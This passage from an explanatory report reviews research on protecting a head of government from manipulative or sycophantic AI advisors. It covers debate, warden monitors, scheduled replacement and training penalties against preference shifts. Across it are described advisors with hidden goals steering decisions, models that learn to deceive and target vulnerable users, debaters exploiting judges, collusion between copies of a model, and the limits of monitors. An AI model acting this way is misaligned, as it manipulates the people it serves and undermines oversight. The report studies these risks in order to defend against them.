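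The researchers kept only versions of these debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the rhetoric in them was not a random sample. Training might similarly select for persuasive techniques. Carro and colleagues cite Wells and colleagues (2026), who found that training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge. They also cite a more encouraging study by Kenton and colleagues (2026), which found that debate training reduced such exploitation compared with a standard method that relies on AI feedback.

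Only 30% of participants in Liu and colleagues' study correctly identified the side using a technique. These participants chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Judges who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. Attention to evidence may have helped them, or better judges may notice it more. A leader could reasonably insist on short written arguments of equal length, each tied to a document she can open.

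Speaking order may also matter. Liu and colleagues' participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each of the four stories had only one speaking order, so some of this gap may reflect how hard each story was. The AI judge in the 2025 experiment, by contrast, usually favoured the second speaker. Since the direction of any order effect is uncertain, the safest remedy is for both sides to submit each round's argument at the same time.

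A debate format can't fix a badly chosen question. Researchers set the questions in all these experiments, but a head of government can choose her own. If she asks whether the surveillance bill should take effect in January or June, both AIs can argue honestly and well without either arguing against the bill. Lee Jae Myung's dispute with his opponents over Gemini's answers showed how much the wording of a question can matter. Someone other than the leader could set the question, or the rules could let either debater propose an answer that she hadn't listed. Either change would give her less control over the debate, so a leader who prefers agreement may resist it.

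### One model on both sides

The simplest way to hold a debate is to have one model argue both sides. Rahman and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, and Carro and colleagues did it with Claude Opus 4.5, so the gains in human accuracy did not require models from two developers. Using one model is also cheap and ensures that both sides are about equally skilled. The debates in the second experiment were at most 600 words long, which a leader could read in a few minutes.

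Equal ability does not guarantee equally persuasive arguments. In the 2025 experiment, all four models won more often when they defended the answer they had given beforehand. If a model leans towards security, its case for liberty may be less persuasive, much as a human devil's advocate may argue half-heartedly. Yet when another AI compared individual arguments without knowing which side the model favoured, it rated those for the other side as clearer and more relevant. A leader therefore can't detect this bias just by checking whether both cases are well written.

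A model with a hidden aim is a more serious problem, because the theory of debate assumes that each side will try to expose the other's errors. If one system argues both sides and its developer has trained it to favour a surveillance company, it can leave the company's weakest claim unchallenged while appearing to disagree about everything else. Two copies of a model with a hidden aim could do the same without exchanging secret messages.

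One model is probably enough for a routine factual dispute in which the leader trusts the developer and officials can check the sources. For the surveillance bill, she would do better with two models from developers that have no stake in the outcome, each arguing both sides in separate debates. If the figure of nine attacks falls to six no matter which model challenges it, she has good reason to accept the correction. If she finds liberty more important only when a particular model defends it, that is evidence of that model's persuasiveness, and she should return to the weights she wrote down.

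## A second AI that warns the leader of manipulation

A warden is a second AI that reads a leader's conversation with an advisor and privately warns her when it detects manipulation. This requires less of her than a debate between advisors, where she has to read both cases and decide who is right. Wardens have worked well in experiments where an advisor pushed people towards a bad decision in a single conversation. However, they have also discouraged people from following good advice, and the experiments did not test influence that builds up over months.

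### How a warden works

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) introduced the design, in which the second AI is called a warden. After each message from the advisor, the warden reads the whole conversation and either sends the person a private note or stays silent. It doesn't see the advisor's private reasoning, never communicates with the advisor and can't block or rewrite its messages. Most AI monitors watch what a system does, such as the code it writes, and can stop actions that look dangerous. A leader has good reason to prefer a monitor that only advises her, because one that could delete parts of a briefing would control what she reads.

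The warden was an ordinary commercial model with a page of instructions. It was to step in when it saw signs such as suspicious claims, growing pressure after an objection, or attempts to bypass normal procedures. It was to stay silent if a request looked routine, the person was coping well, or its concern was speculative. Each note gave a risk level of medium or high, and two or three sentences with one suggested action.

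### The experiment with 120 people

In the preregistered experiment, 120 participants each had four conversations with an AI advisor and made a decision in each. The advisor had a hidden goal in two conversations, chosen at random, and gave honest help with the same kind of task in the other two. Some participants had a warden throughout and the rest had none. The advisor was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

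The advisor was secretly working towards a particular decision. Participants made that decision 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one.

| Scenario | The advisor's hidden goal | Fall in its success with a warden | Effect of the warden on honest advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Sell a fund with a high broker fee | 45 points | Some people avoided the fund with the best expected return |
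| File access | Gain access to all of the user's personal files | 39 points | People shared less, but usually offered specific files instead |
| Board pitch | Win support for the riskier plan | 38 points | More people chose the better plan |
| Hiring | Get the weaker candidate hired | 19 points (not significant) | Fewer people chose the stronger candidate |

The hiring result may be due to the small sample, since each scenario had only about 60 conversations with a manipulative advisor, split between people with and without a warden. But hiring may also be harder to monitor. An honest colleague and a dishonest one both compare the candidates' strengths, and the right choice depends on how much each strength matters. In this respect, hiring is more like a decision on a surveillance bill than a question about which files a program needs.

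Giving the advisor each participant's personality scores and answers to a few knowledge questions didn't significantly increase its success. The estimated effects ranged from −19 to +20 points across scenarios, so the experiment was too small to rule out a benefit. A leader's regular advisor would also have far more information about her than this one had about the participants.

### Weaker wardens in simulations

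Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in 14 scenarios, in which another AI played the person. Advisors with a hidden goal succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden and 12.3% with one.

The warden didn't have to be as capable as the advisor. Advisors succeeded 13.5% of the time against a warden no more capable than the AI it was protecting, and 10.8% against one as capable as the advisor. This is encouraging for a government that buys its advisor from a leading developer but wants to run the warden on its own computers, where it may have to use a smaller model.

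The simulations don't show how a weak warden would perform against an advisor trying to avoid detection, because the advisors' published instructions did not mention a warden. The simulated people also followed the warden's notes much more closely than real people did, so the researchers recommend using the simulations to compare wardens, not to predict how humans will behave.

### Whether the warning needs a warden

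In the simulations, advisors' success was 23 points lower when the warden could explain its concern than when it could send only a fixed notice of risk, so the content of the warning mattered, not just the reminder to be careful.

A fixed notice can considerably reduce how far an AI shifts real people's views. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with an AI that was trying to change their views. Some first read a short statement that AI systems can have motives of their own and may present information selectively. This cut the change in their views by about half. Telling people which way the AI would argue made no significant further difference.

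Two other experiments tested live warnings. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that steered them at ten scripted points. For some participants, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked when a separate AI detected steering. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Half saw labels that identified the manipulation in each reply and the aim it might serve.

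| Study | Form of warning | Influence without the warning | Influence with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachowiak and colleagues | Private notes from a warden | 65.4% of decisions | 30.4% of decisions |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Alerts that users could dismiss | 71.7% of decisions | 53.7% of decisions |
| Smith and colleagues | Labels on the chatbot's replies | 15.3-point shift in belief | 3.3-point shift in belief |
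| Orchinik and Rand | Fixed statement, no monitor | 8.4-point shift in attitude | About half that shift |

The labels in Smith and colleagues' experiment came from a plan that the chatbot wrote before each reply, which a real warden would not have. When the researchers had another AI identify the manipulation from the text alone, it agreed with human annotators little more often than chance. The two annotators agreed only moderately with each other. The 78% reduction in belief change is therefore closer to what a perfect detector might achieve than to what a leader could expect now.

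The alerts in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment changed people's choices without making them better at spotting manipulation. In every group, with or without alerts, at least half the participants flagged no manipulative messages themselves. Requiring a written reply to each alert didn't improve their detection either. A leader who used a warden for a year might be no better protected after she stopped than before she started.

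A leader could easily have a fixed warning at the top of every briefing. But it would be the same whether or not the advisor was being honest, and after a few weeks she would probably stop reading it. A warden takes more resources to run, which is worthwhile only if its warnings depend on whether the advisor is being honest.

### False alarms when most advice is honest

In the human experiment, participants with honest advisors made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often when a warden was present. In the simulations, the drop was 14.8 points.

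Some of the warnings behind these figures mistook a fair discussion of trade-offs for steering. In the hiring scenario, a warden objected when an honest advisor raised doubts about a candidate the participant had just expressed a preference for. In the investment scenario, participants were supposed to maximise their returns, and an honest advisor emphasised the fund with the best expected return. The warden described this as an attempt to guide the participant's answer.

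At the rates in the human experiment, a warden would prevent more bad decisions than it caused only if more than about one consultation in five were manipulative. Half the conversations in the experiment were, so the 35-point fall in manipulative advisors' success outweighed the bad decisions the warden caused in the other half. If only 5 of a leader's next 100 consultations were manipulative, a warden would prevent about two bad decisions (5 × 0.35) and cause about eight (95 × 0.086).

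This calculation treats all bad decisions as equally harmful. If giving in to manipulation is ten times as harmful as rejecting good advice, the warden is worth having when at least about one consultation in 42 is manipulative. That tenfold ratio may be reasonable for a decision to go to war. It is less reasonable for an honest warning of an attack, which a leader could reject because the warden wrongly flagged it as manipulation.

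The same problem affects how much each warning tells her. If a share *b* of messages is manipulative, and the warden flags a share *h* of those and a share *f* of honest ones, the share of its warnings that are correct is

*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

In the group that could dismiss its alerts, Poonsiriwong and colleagues' monitor flagged about 87% of the scripted messages and 23% of the others. Since 10 of the 28 messages were scripted, about two-thirds of its alerts were correct. If a head of government received one briefing each morning for two years, and 10 of the 730 were manipulative, the same monitor would correctly flag about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 163 honest ones, so 19 out of 20 warnings would be wrong. For half its warnings to be correct, it could flag only about one honest briefing in 80.

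Training an AI specifically to detect manipulation helps, but perhaps not enough. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) tested whether AI could tell when a sales message exploited a customer's distress or money troubles. Off-the-shelf models were right at most 62% of the time. Detectors trained for the task reached 79% from the sales message alone and 83% when they also had the customer's message, but they did worse on a type of vulnerability missing from their training.

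After many false alarms, the leader may ignore the warden or turn it off. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) proposes a similar "guardian angel" that flags decisions a person might regret, and predicts that people will tolerate such systems only if they are very reliable. A simple improvement would be to show the leader only high-risk warnings and send the rest to her officials. In Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations, high-risk warnings were more than twice as common with manipulative advisors as with honest ones, while medium-risk warnings were more common with honest advisors.

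### Influence without a manipulative message

A warden that flagged every pushy message could still miss preference capture. In the head of government's two-year drift, each briefing could pass inspection on its own. The conversations in Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment lasted only 9 to 11 messages, so it did not test whether a warden can detect such a slow change.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that brief conversations with a chatbot moved people's moral values in a chosen direction and that the changes persisted. It suggests that people may not notice such influence. It also cites a study in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after a warning about the bias. This finding is less hopeful than Orchinik and Rand's, and it concerns influence closer to the kind a leader should worry about.

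A warden that only checked facts would miss some manipulation. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an AI that was allowed to make only true statements still increased people's belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points on average, about a third of the effect without the restriction. The AI could no longer invent evidence, but it could emphasise suggestive facts and leave out context. A warden that reads only the conversation cannot know what the advisor left out, so it would also need the original reports.

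The warden would probably also miss manipulation that takes the form of agreement. Its instructions were mostly about pressure, and an advisor that tells a leader what she wants to hear doesn't need to apply any. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment, people followed the chatbot's steering most often (77% of the time) when it came with flattery, and they flagged only 4% of those messages. The false alarm in the hiring scenario suggests that a warden could make this worse. If it objects when an advisor questions her preferred candidate but stays silent when an advisor praises the choice, it will discourage disagreement that she needs to hear.

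A warden designed to detect slow influence would have to work differently. It could compare three months of the advisor's summaries with the reports behind them, count what they included and left out, and show the leader the totals. It could also remind her of priorities she had written down earlier, much as Forethought's guardian angel would flag actions that conflict with a person's stated values. These checks would give her something specific to look at, but they remain untested against gradual changes in values.

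The timing of the warning also matters. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), most people who chose products after an AI's sales pitch kept their choices even after learning about the persuasion. A quarterly review might therefore reveal a drift in preferences that the leader no longer wants to reverse.

### The warden as a new influence

A warden may share the advisor's leanings, since systems from different developers often make the same errors. In the experiment, the advisor was instructed to pursue an aim that the warden did not have, which made its behaviour easier to recognise than a bias both systems had acquired in training would be. If both AIs give security more weight than the leader does, the warden will rate a summary that puts security first as balanced. A warden from another developer may help, but officials would need to test it on examples of the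 bias they are worried about.

The warden can also change what the leader wants. In the investment scenario, its warnings strengthened some participants' existing wish to avoid the worst outcome. How much risk to accept for a higher return is a preference, so the warden influenced a preference even though its purpose was to protect participants from influence. A warden that repeatedly warns a leader to be suspicious of arguments for liberty could affect her priorities as much as an advisor could, and she might be less guarded with it because its job is to protect her. Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5.

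People are poor at noticing when such trust is misplaced. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a series of reasoning questions with an AI. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. When they didn't learn the answers, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time. A leader will rarely find out whether a warning was correct, so she is likely to be in the same position as the participants who didn't learn the answers.

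Officials could give her some of the missing feedback by occasionally inserting test briefings, some honest and some slanted, and later telling her which ones the warden had judged correctly. She would have to agree to this in advance, and they would have to reveal each test before she acted on it. She would then learn how often the warden misses slanted briefings and how often it objects to honest ones. But officials would need a standard for what counts as slanted. If they based it on her current views, which have drifted for two years, the warden would pass by agreeing with the preferences the advisor had given her.

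## Replacing the advisor at intervals

Scheduled replacement, unlike a warden, does not depend on anyone recognising manipulation. The leader uses one AI advisor for a fixed period, such as six months, and then officials switch her to another system or at least clear the advisor's memory. This limits how long any one system can influence her priorities. No published experiment seems to have tested whether replacement reduces an AI's influence, so the case for it relies on studies of AI memory and on the experience of institutions that rotate auditors and diplomats.

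### Why influence may grow with use

Repeated exposure and growing trust both take time, and an advisor that remembers the leader may gain a further advantage. Many chatbots store notes about a user and add them to later conversations. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 200 questions that called for a neutral answer, along with notes about the user's beliefs or identity. A model failed a question if at least one of its three answers deferred to those notes. The median failure rate was 97.8%, and the best model failed on 59% of questions. *PersistBench* searched for combinations of notes and questions that would cause failures, so these rates don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. But switching the memory off substantially reduced failures.

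Condensed notes may be worse than a full record. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that models with memory systems were more sycophantic than models that read the earlier conversations, and that extracting notes substantially increased the sycophancy. A note that a leader "puts security first" may leave out the doubts she expressed at the time.

Those two studies measured the models' answers, not their effect on people. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment with people, an AI argued for an assigned ranking of options. It influenced participants more when it used personal context about them, although it offered no new evidence and they didn't consider it more trustworthy or competent. A leader may therefore not notice when an advisor becomes more persuasive because of what it knows about her.

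### A simple drift model

In the hypothetical case, the weight the head of government put on security rose from 0.50 to 0.70 in two years. Suppose each AI system pushes her weight up or down at its own constant monthly rate, and these rates vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. After 24 months with one system, the standard deviation of her total shift is 24 × 0.01 = 0.24. If the rates follow a bell curve, she has about a 40% chance of moving at least 0.20 in either direction.

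With four unrelated systems for six months each, every system contributes a shift with a standard deviation of 0.06. Some of these shifts cancel out, so the total has a standard deviation of √(4 × 0.06²) = 0.12. The chance of moving at least 0.20 falls to about 10%. In general, *k* unrelated systems that divide *T* months equally give a standard deviation of

0.01 × *T* / √*k*.

Rotation does not remove a push that all the systems share. If every system also moves her 0.005 a month towards security, this adds 0.12 over two years, however many systems she uses. The table shows how likely she is to end up above 0.57, the weight at which she would sign the surveillance bill.

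| Advisors over 24 months | Standard deviation of her shift | Chance she would sign, no shared push | Chance she would sign, shared push towards security |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 0.24 | 38% | 58% |
| Four systems, six months each | 0.12 | 28% | 66% |
| Twelve systems, two months each | 0.07 | 15% | 76% |

If the AI advisors share a bias, rotating them makes the leader more likely to sign a bill that she would originally have refused. A single advisor might happen to lean towards liberty strongly enough to offset the shared bias, but rotation makes this less likely because it averages out the advisors' individual leanings. Rotation is therefore useful only if the advisors' leanings really differ.

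The number of different systems matters more in this model than how often she switches. Alternating between two systems every month gives a standard deviation of 0.17, the same as using each for a year. Consulting four systems together, with equal influence, gives 0.12, the same as using them in turn. Consulting all four together would take more of her time each morning, but she could see the advisors disagree before she decided.

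The monthly rate may not be constant. If a system's push starts at zero and grows steadily as it learns about her, six months with it would move her only a sixteenth as far as 24 months would. Four six-month terms with different systems would then reduce the standard deviation to an eighth of its original value, and a push shared by all the systems to a quarter. If the growth came entirely from stored memory, clearing one system's memory every six months would also reduce its push to a quarter. But if an advisor is most persuasive when its arguments are new to her, frequent replacement could increase the total influence on her. Researchers would need to follow people for months to find out which pattern is more accurate.

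### Rotating auditors

Since 2016, the European Union has required listed companies, banks and insurers to change the outside firm that audits their accounts, usually within ten years. Countries can allow longer under certain conditions, and the old firm can't return for four years. Lawmakers feared that auditors would become too trusting of long-standing clients.

*Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?* (Federsel, 2024) examined 6,103 annual audits in 29 European countries. When a company changed its audit firm, the issues the auditor reported as most significant changed considerably. When the same firm assigned a new lead partner, these issues changed only slightly. The larger change appeared only in the year the company switched firms.

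A change in the issues auditors raise doesn't show that their work has improved, and the evidence on quality is mixed. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* (Federsel, Horton and colleagues, 2021) found that in Italy only changes of partner improved quality. Mnif and Bouassida (2026), as summarised in EUTRUST's *Did EU Audit Reform Deliver?*, found that audit quality rose after the EU's reforms, but that longer relationships between auditors and clients were associated with better audits. The reforms also included other measures, so rotation may not have caused the improvement.

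The evidence on cost is also mixed. *Implementing mandatory audit firm rotation* cites an argument by Gómez-Aguilar and colleagues (2018) that rotation would probably raise fees and reduce auditors' knowledge of their clients, without necessarily improving audits. But among Dutch listed companies that changed audit firms between 2012 and 2016, the median fee fell by 4% in the first year, and the largest companies received bigger discounts. Still, most of the auditors, companies and investors who answered a Dutch survey in 2017 thought a new firm's first year brought higher overall costs and a greater risk of errors.

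The EU also hoped that rotation would give smaller firms a chance to compete. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* estimates that rotation reduced the largest firms' dominance little or not at all, and Thomadakis (2025), in *A decade of EU audit reform*, reports that the market still has few major firms. A government that rotates AI advisors would face a similar shortage, because few developers make leading systems and the government may rule out foreign developers for security reasons. If it also barred each developer from returning for several years, it could soon run out of acceptable advisors.

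The comparison with auditing fits sycophancy best. An auditor may become lenient with a familiar client, and an AI with stored notes may become more agreeable to a familiar user. A replacement for either starts without that history. But preference capture also changes the leader, who keeps her altered priorities after the advisor is gone. A new auditor can correct last year's accounts by checking the original records. A new AI advisor would likewise need a record of the leader's earlier priorities to tell that they have changed.

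### Rotating diplomats

American ambassadors usually serve for about three years. *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy* (Malis, 2021) uses this schedule to measure what happens when they leave. Governments may recall an ambassador because relations are already bad, so the study focuses on changes that could be predicted from an arrival three years earlier. An ambassador's departure or replacement raised the chance that a military dispute with the host country would begin that year by 2.2 percentage points, compared with a rate of about 1% in years without a change. American exports there also fell by about 10%.

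These figures combine the effects of a new ambassador with those of having no ambassador, since a post typically stayed vacant for about 100 days. Malis (2023) found that the officials who ran embassies in the meantime sent fewer diplomatic cables and were much less likely to meet or phone the president. A new AI advisor could avoid such a vacancy by starting before the old one stops. It might still have less influence during the handover, because a leader may consult an unfamiliar system less often or take its warnings less seriously.

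Diplomats may also come to favour the country where they work. In *Who decides who gets in?*, Lindsey studied what happened when Britain moved visa decisions from local embassies to regional and domestic centres. The number of visas issued fell by 12–15%, although the formal rules had not changed. Embassy officials may have issued more visas because living in a country made them more sympathetic to it, or because they answered to an ambassador who wanted good relations. Lindsey could not separate these explanations. The study compared locations and not lengths of service, so it gives only indirect support for rotation. It also suggests a risk of changing advisors, because a new AI system may interpret the same instructions differently and shift policy in a direction no one chose.

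### Lost context and attachment

A new advisor can mislead the leader because it lacks context. If it doesn't know about the police files that lowered the surveillance bill's expected security gain from 9 units to 6, it may give her the higher figure again. She would then sign the bill even with her original priorities, although the advisor was replaced to protect those priorities and prevent that decision.

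The time a new advisor needs to learn the background limits how often replacement makes sense. If that takes a month, a leader who replaced her advisor every six months would spend a sixth of her time with one that was still learning, and replacing it every two months would raise that to half. Rivals who kept a familiar system would avoid these delays.

A head of government may also resist losing an advisor she likes. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they missed the older model's warmth, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. A head of government could put even more pressure on her officials to bring an advisor back.

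Repeated use can strengthen this attachment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that relationship-seeking AI could lead users to see AI as a friend rather than a tool and to want more AI companionship. People liked this type of AI most in single conversations, but grew to like more functional models over time. A leader who chose each new advisor after a short trial might therefore pick the friendliest one. Officials could avoid this by fixing the order of advisors before the leader tries any of them.

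### New versions and new developers

Upgrading to a developer's latest model is simpler than switching to a competitor, but it probably protects the leader less. The new version may have the same base model and much of the same training data, and the developer may transfer the leader's stored notes to it. Federsel found that a new partner in the same audit firm changes little, which suggests that a new model from the same developer might also change little, although accounting firms and AI developers standardise their work in different ways.

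In the drift model, if the leader uses four successive versions of one developer's system for six months each, and the versions' leanings have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of her total shift is 0.22. That is barely below the 0.24 for a single unchanged system, whereas four unrelated systems would reduce it to 0.12. The 0.8 correlation is illustrative, so officials would need to test how similar successive versions are. They would also need to ask developers to report every update, because an update could change an advisor's leanings without changing its name.

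### What the next advisor should remember

Clearing all memory would remove useful facts as well as the notes that encourage sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues tested filters that passed on only notes that closely resembled the question. The strictest filter cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but models then failed to use helpful notes 97% of the time, up from 20%. Having another AI select the notes preserved more of the useful ones but hardly reduced sycophancy.

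A government could instead decide in advance which kinds of information to keep. The next advisor needs past decisions, promises to other governments and original documents such as the police files, but not notes on which arguments the leader finds convincing. EU rules require an outgoing audit firm to prepare a handover file. An outgoing AI advisor could use such a file to pass its own slant to its successor, so officials should write it instead. They should include the priorities that the leader recorded before she used any AI advisor. If the file lists only her current weight of 0.70 on security, the new system will treat the result of the drift as her true preference.

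Memory shared across a government would make replacement less effective. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* recommends against large shared memory banks because they would help copies of an AI coordinate, but notes that AIs could also coordinate through shared documents. Even without coordination, a new advisor may rely on reports that the old one wrote for the leader's staff.

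Shared memory also lets information from one task affect another, as *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out. If the leader tells a scheduling assistant that someone mugged her brother, a briefing system with access to the same notes could use street crime to argue for the surveillance bill. Separate memories for each office and task would reduce this risk, although people would have to repeat some information. The leader should also be able to read what each system has stored about her.

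Officials could also replace an advisor when the leader's priorities have moved too far, without waiting for a fixed date. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting both the size of each change a system causes in a person's preferences and the total change over a period. The head of government's drift was so gradual that a limit on daily changes would probably miss it. A limit of 0.05 on the total change under each advisor would trigger a replacement after about six months. But four successive advisors could each move her 0.05 in the same direction, taking her from 0.50 to 0.70. Officials would therefore need to measure the total change from the priorities she recorded at the start, not from the arrival of each new advisor.

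## Training an advisor not to shift the leader's preferences

Replacing an advisor limits how long it can influence the leader, but the next one may behave the same way if its developer trained it the same way. Ordinary training can reward an AI for changing what people want. Researchers have proposed penalising such changes during training, or removing the reward for them. The proposals work in simulations, and related methods have improved language models, but no one seems to have tested how any of them affects a real person's values over months or years.

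### Why training can reward influence

Developers train AI advisors partly by scoring each answer on how much people approve of it. An advisor can raise its score by giving better answers or by changing people so that they approve of the answers it already gives, and the score doesn't show which of these happened.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories at first, so the AI loses 100 points for showing him one. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the AI then gains 100 points for each one it shows him. An AI trained to maximise its total points over three or more steps will therefore convert him. Bob ends up satisfied, although he would have objected at the start.

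The same could happen to the head of government in the hypothetical case. If her briefings lean towards security, she will probably rate them higher once her weight on security has risen from 0.50 to 0.70, so training on two years of her ratings would reward that shift. Most preference training uses people's immediate reactions and would miss such a slow effect, but the risk grows if developers train on longer interactions.

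Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Officials who tried out such an advisor themselves might therefore find nothing wrong with it.

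### How preference training amplifies sycophancy

Training can also make an advisor too agreeable without teaching it to manipulate anyone. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of preference training. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In an idealised version, training multiplies each answer's probability by *e*ᵝʳ, where *r* is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours high-reward answers, then rescales the results to sum to one.

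Suppose a share *p* of a model's answers agree with a user's false belief before training. Let *m*₁ be the average of *e*ᵝʳ among those answers and *m*₀ the average among answers that correct the belief. Training then changes the share that agree by

*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / (*pm*₁ + (1 − *p*)*m*₀).

If the head of government wrongly says that a pilot programme stopped nine attacks, a model might agree half the time before training. With *m*₁ = 1.5 and *m*₀ = 1, training raises this to 60%. If the model strongly favoured the right figure and agreed only 2% of the time, the rate would rise to 3%. The same formula applies to other behaviour, such as siding with the leader on a question of value. Models' answers to those questions may be less firm, which would leave more room for training to increase agreement with the leader.

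The difference in reward can come from the people who compare the answers. Shapira and colleagues show that if these people favour agreement on average, allowing for how strong each preference is, a reward model that fits their comparisons well will give agreement a higher reward. They conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who asked the question also judges the answers, because people tend to like answers that repeat their own mistakes. A leader who rated her own briefings would create this problem.

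To measure the bias, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On about 30–40% of questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others.

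Human raters may not be the only cause. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that flattery, vagueness and other superficial features of answers had an average correlation of +0.36 with reward models' preferences but −0.12 with people's. Reward models can therefore favour features that people slightly dislike, and more careful human ratings alone might not fix this.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest amount that keeps training from increasing agreement is ln(*m*₁/*m*₀)/β, or zero if training wouldn't increase it anyway. In the example, with β = 1, this amount is 0.41, which brings agreement back down from 60% to 50%. They prove that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible while keeping it no more sycophantic than before training. The penalty doesn't remove the sycophancy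 that was already there.

They did not test this minimal correction, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a system chose the best of several answers. A government that couldn't retrain its advisor could use the penalty this way. But it would need a reliable way to detect agreement, and agreement expressed through selective framing is hard to detect. The correction also covers only false beliefs. A leader who says that security matters more than liberty has not made a factual mistake, so the penalty would not deter an advisor from encouraging her.

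### Do users and preference models favour disempowering answers?

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for cases that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left a value judgement or a decision involving personal values to the AI. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe problem, but it occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

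The researchers also examined over 500,000 interactions that users had rated. The share of thumbs-up ratings was above average for interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and for those with signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when users had acted, or made value judgements, in ways that didn't reflect their own values, and these users often expressed regret. Approval therefore seems to discourage harm that users notice, but it may reward unnoticed harm, and a captured leader would probably not notice that their preferences had shifted.

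A further test examined a standard preference model, a reward model trained on people's preferences to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers created 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. The preference model then chose among the answers. Its choices were disempowering about as often as answers picked without it, and it sometimes chose a disempowering answer when a better one was available.

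The preference model thus did not show the strong liking for disempowerment that user ratings might suggest, but it gave little protection against it. The result is approximate, because the AI that classified the answers sometimes gave different verdicts on seemingly equivalent ones. Sharma and colleagues propose adding an explicit measure of empowerment to preference models and using people's long-term outcomes instead of their immediate satisfaction. For a leader, the choice of outcome would matter, because if developers measured her satisfaction after two years, successful preference capture could count as a good result.

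### A penalty on preference shifts

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) presents a more direct method for systems that choose which articles or videos people see. The researchers first train a model on records of what users saw and chose. They assume that people are more likely to choose items they like more, so the model can use these records to estimate what users liked at each point and predict what they will like next.

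Before anyone deploys a new recommender, the model simulates how users would respond to it. It predicts a user's choice, adds it to the user's record, updates the estimated preferences and repeats. The researchers compared the simulated preferences with two baselines for the course preferences would otherwise take. One kept users' initial preferences fixed, and the other let preferences develop while users saw random items, to approximate having no recommender.

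The penalty measures how much more users like the recommended items under their new preferences than they would have under the baseline preferences. The gap is large if the system has made people enthusiastic about things they would otherwise have disliked. Training maximises engagement minus a weighted penalty for each gap. In the simulations, the researchers gave equal weight to how much users liked the items under their current, initial and random-baseline preferences, which is equivalent to subtracting a third of each gap from engagement.

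| Simulated recommender | Value by current preferences (engagement) | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-baseline preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Trained for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Trained for long-term engagement with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% but kept users much closer to both baselines. The penalised system was trained to maximise the sum, so the higher sum shows that the training worked but not that users were better off. When the researchers trained the systems on the model's estimates instead of the true simulated preferences, the penalty still raised the sum from 3.36 to 15.52.

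These were small simulations with artificial users, and the researchers chose conditions in which a recommender could gain by manipulating people. Later work has examined what such a penalty should protect and how to apply penalties to language models.

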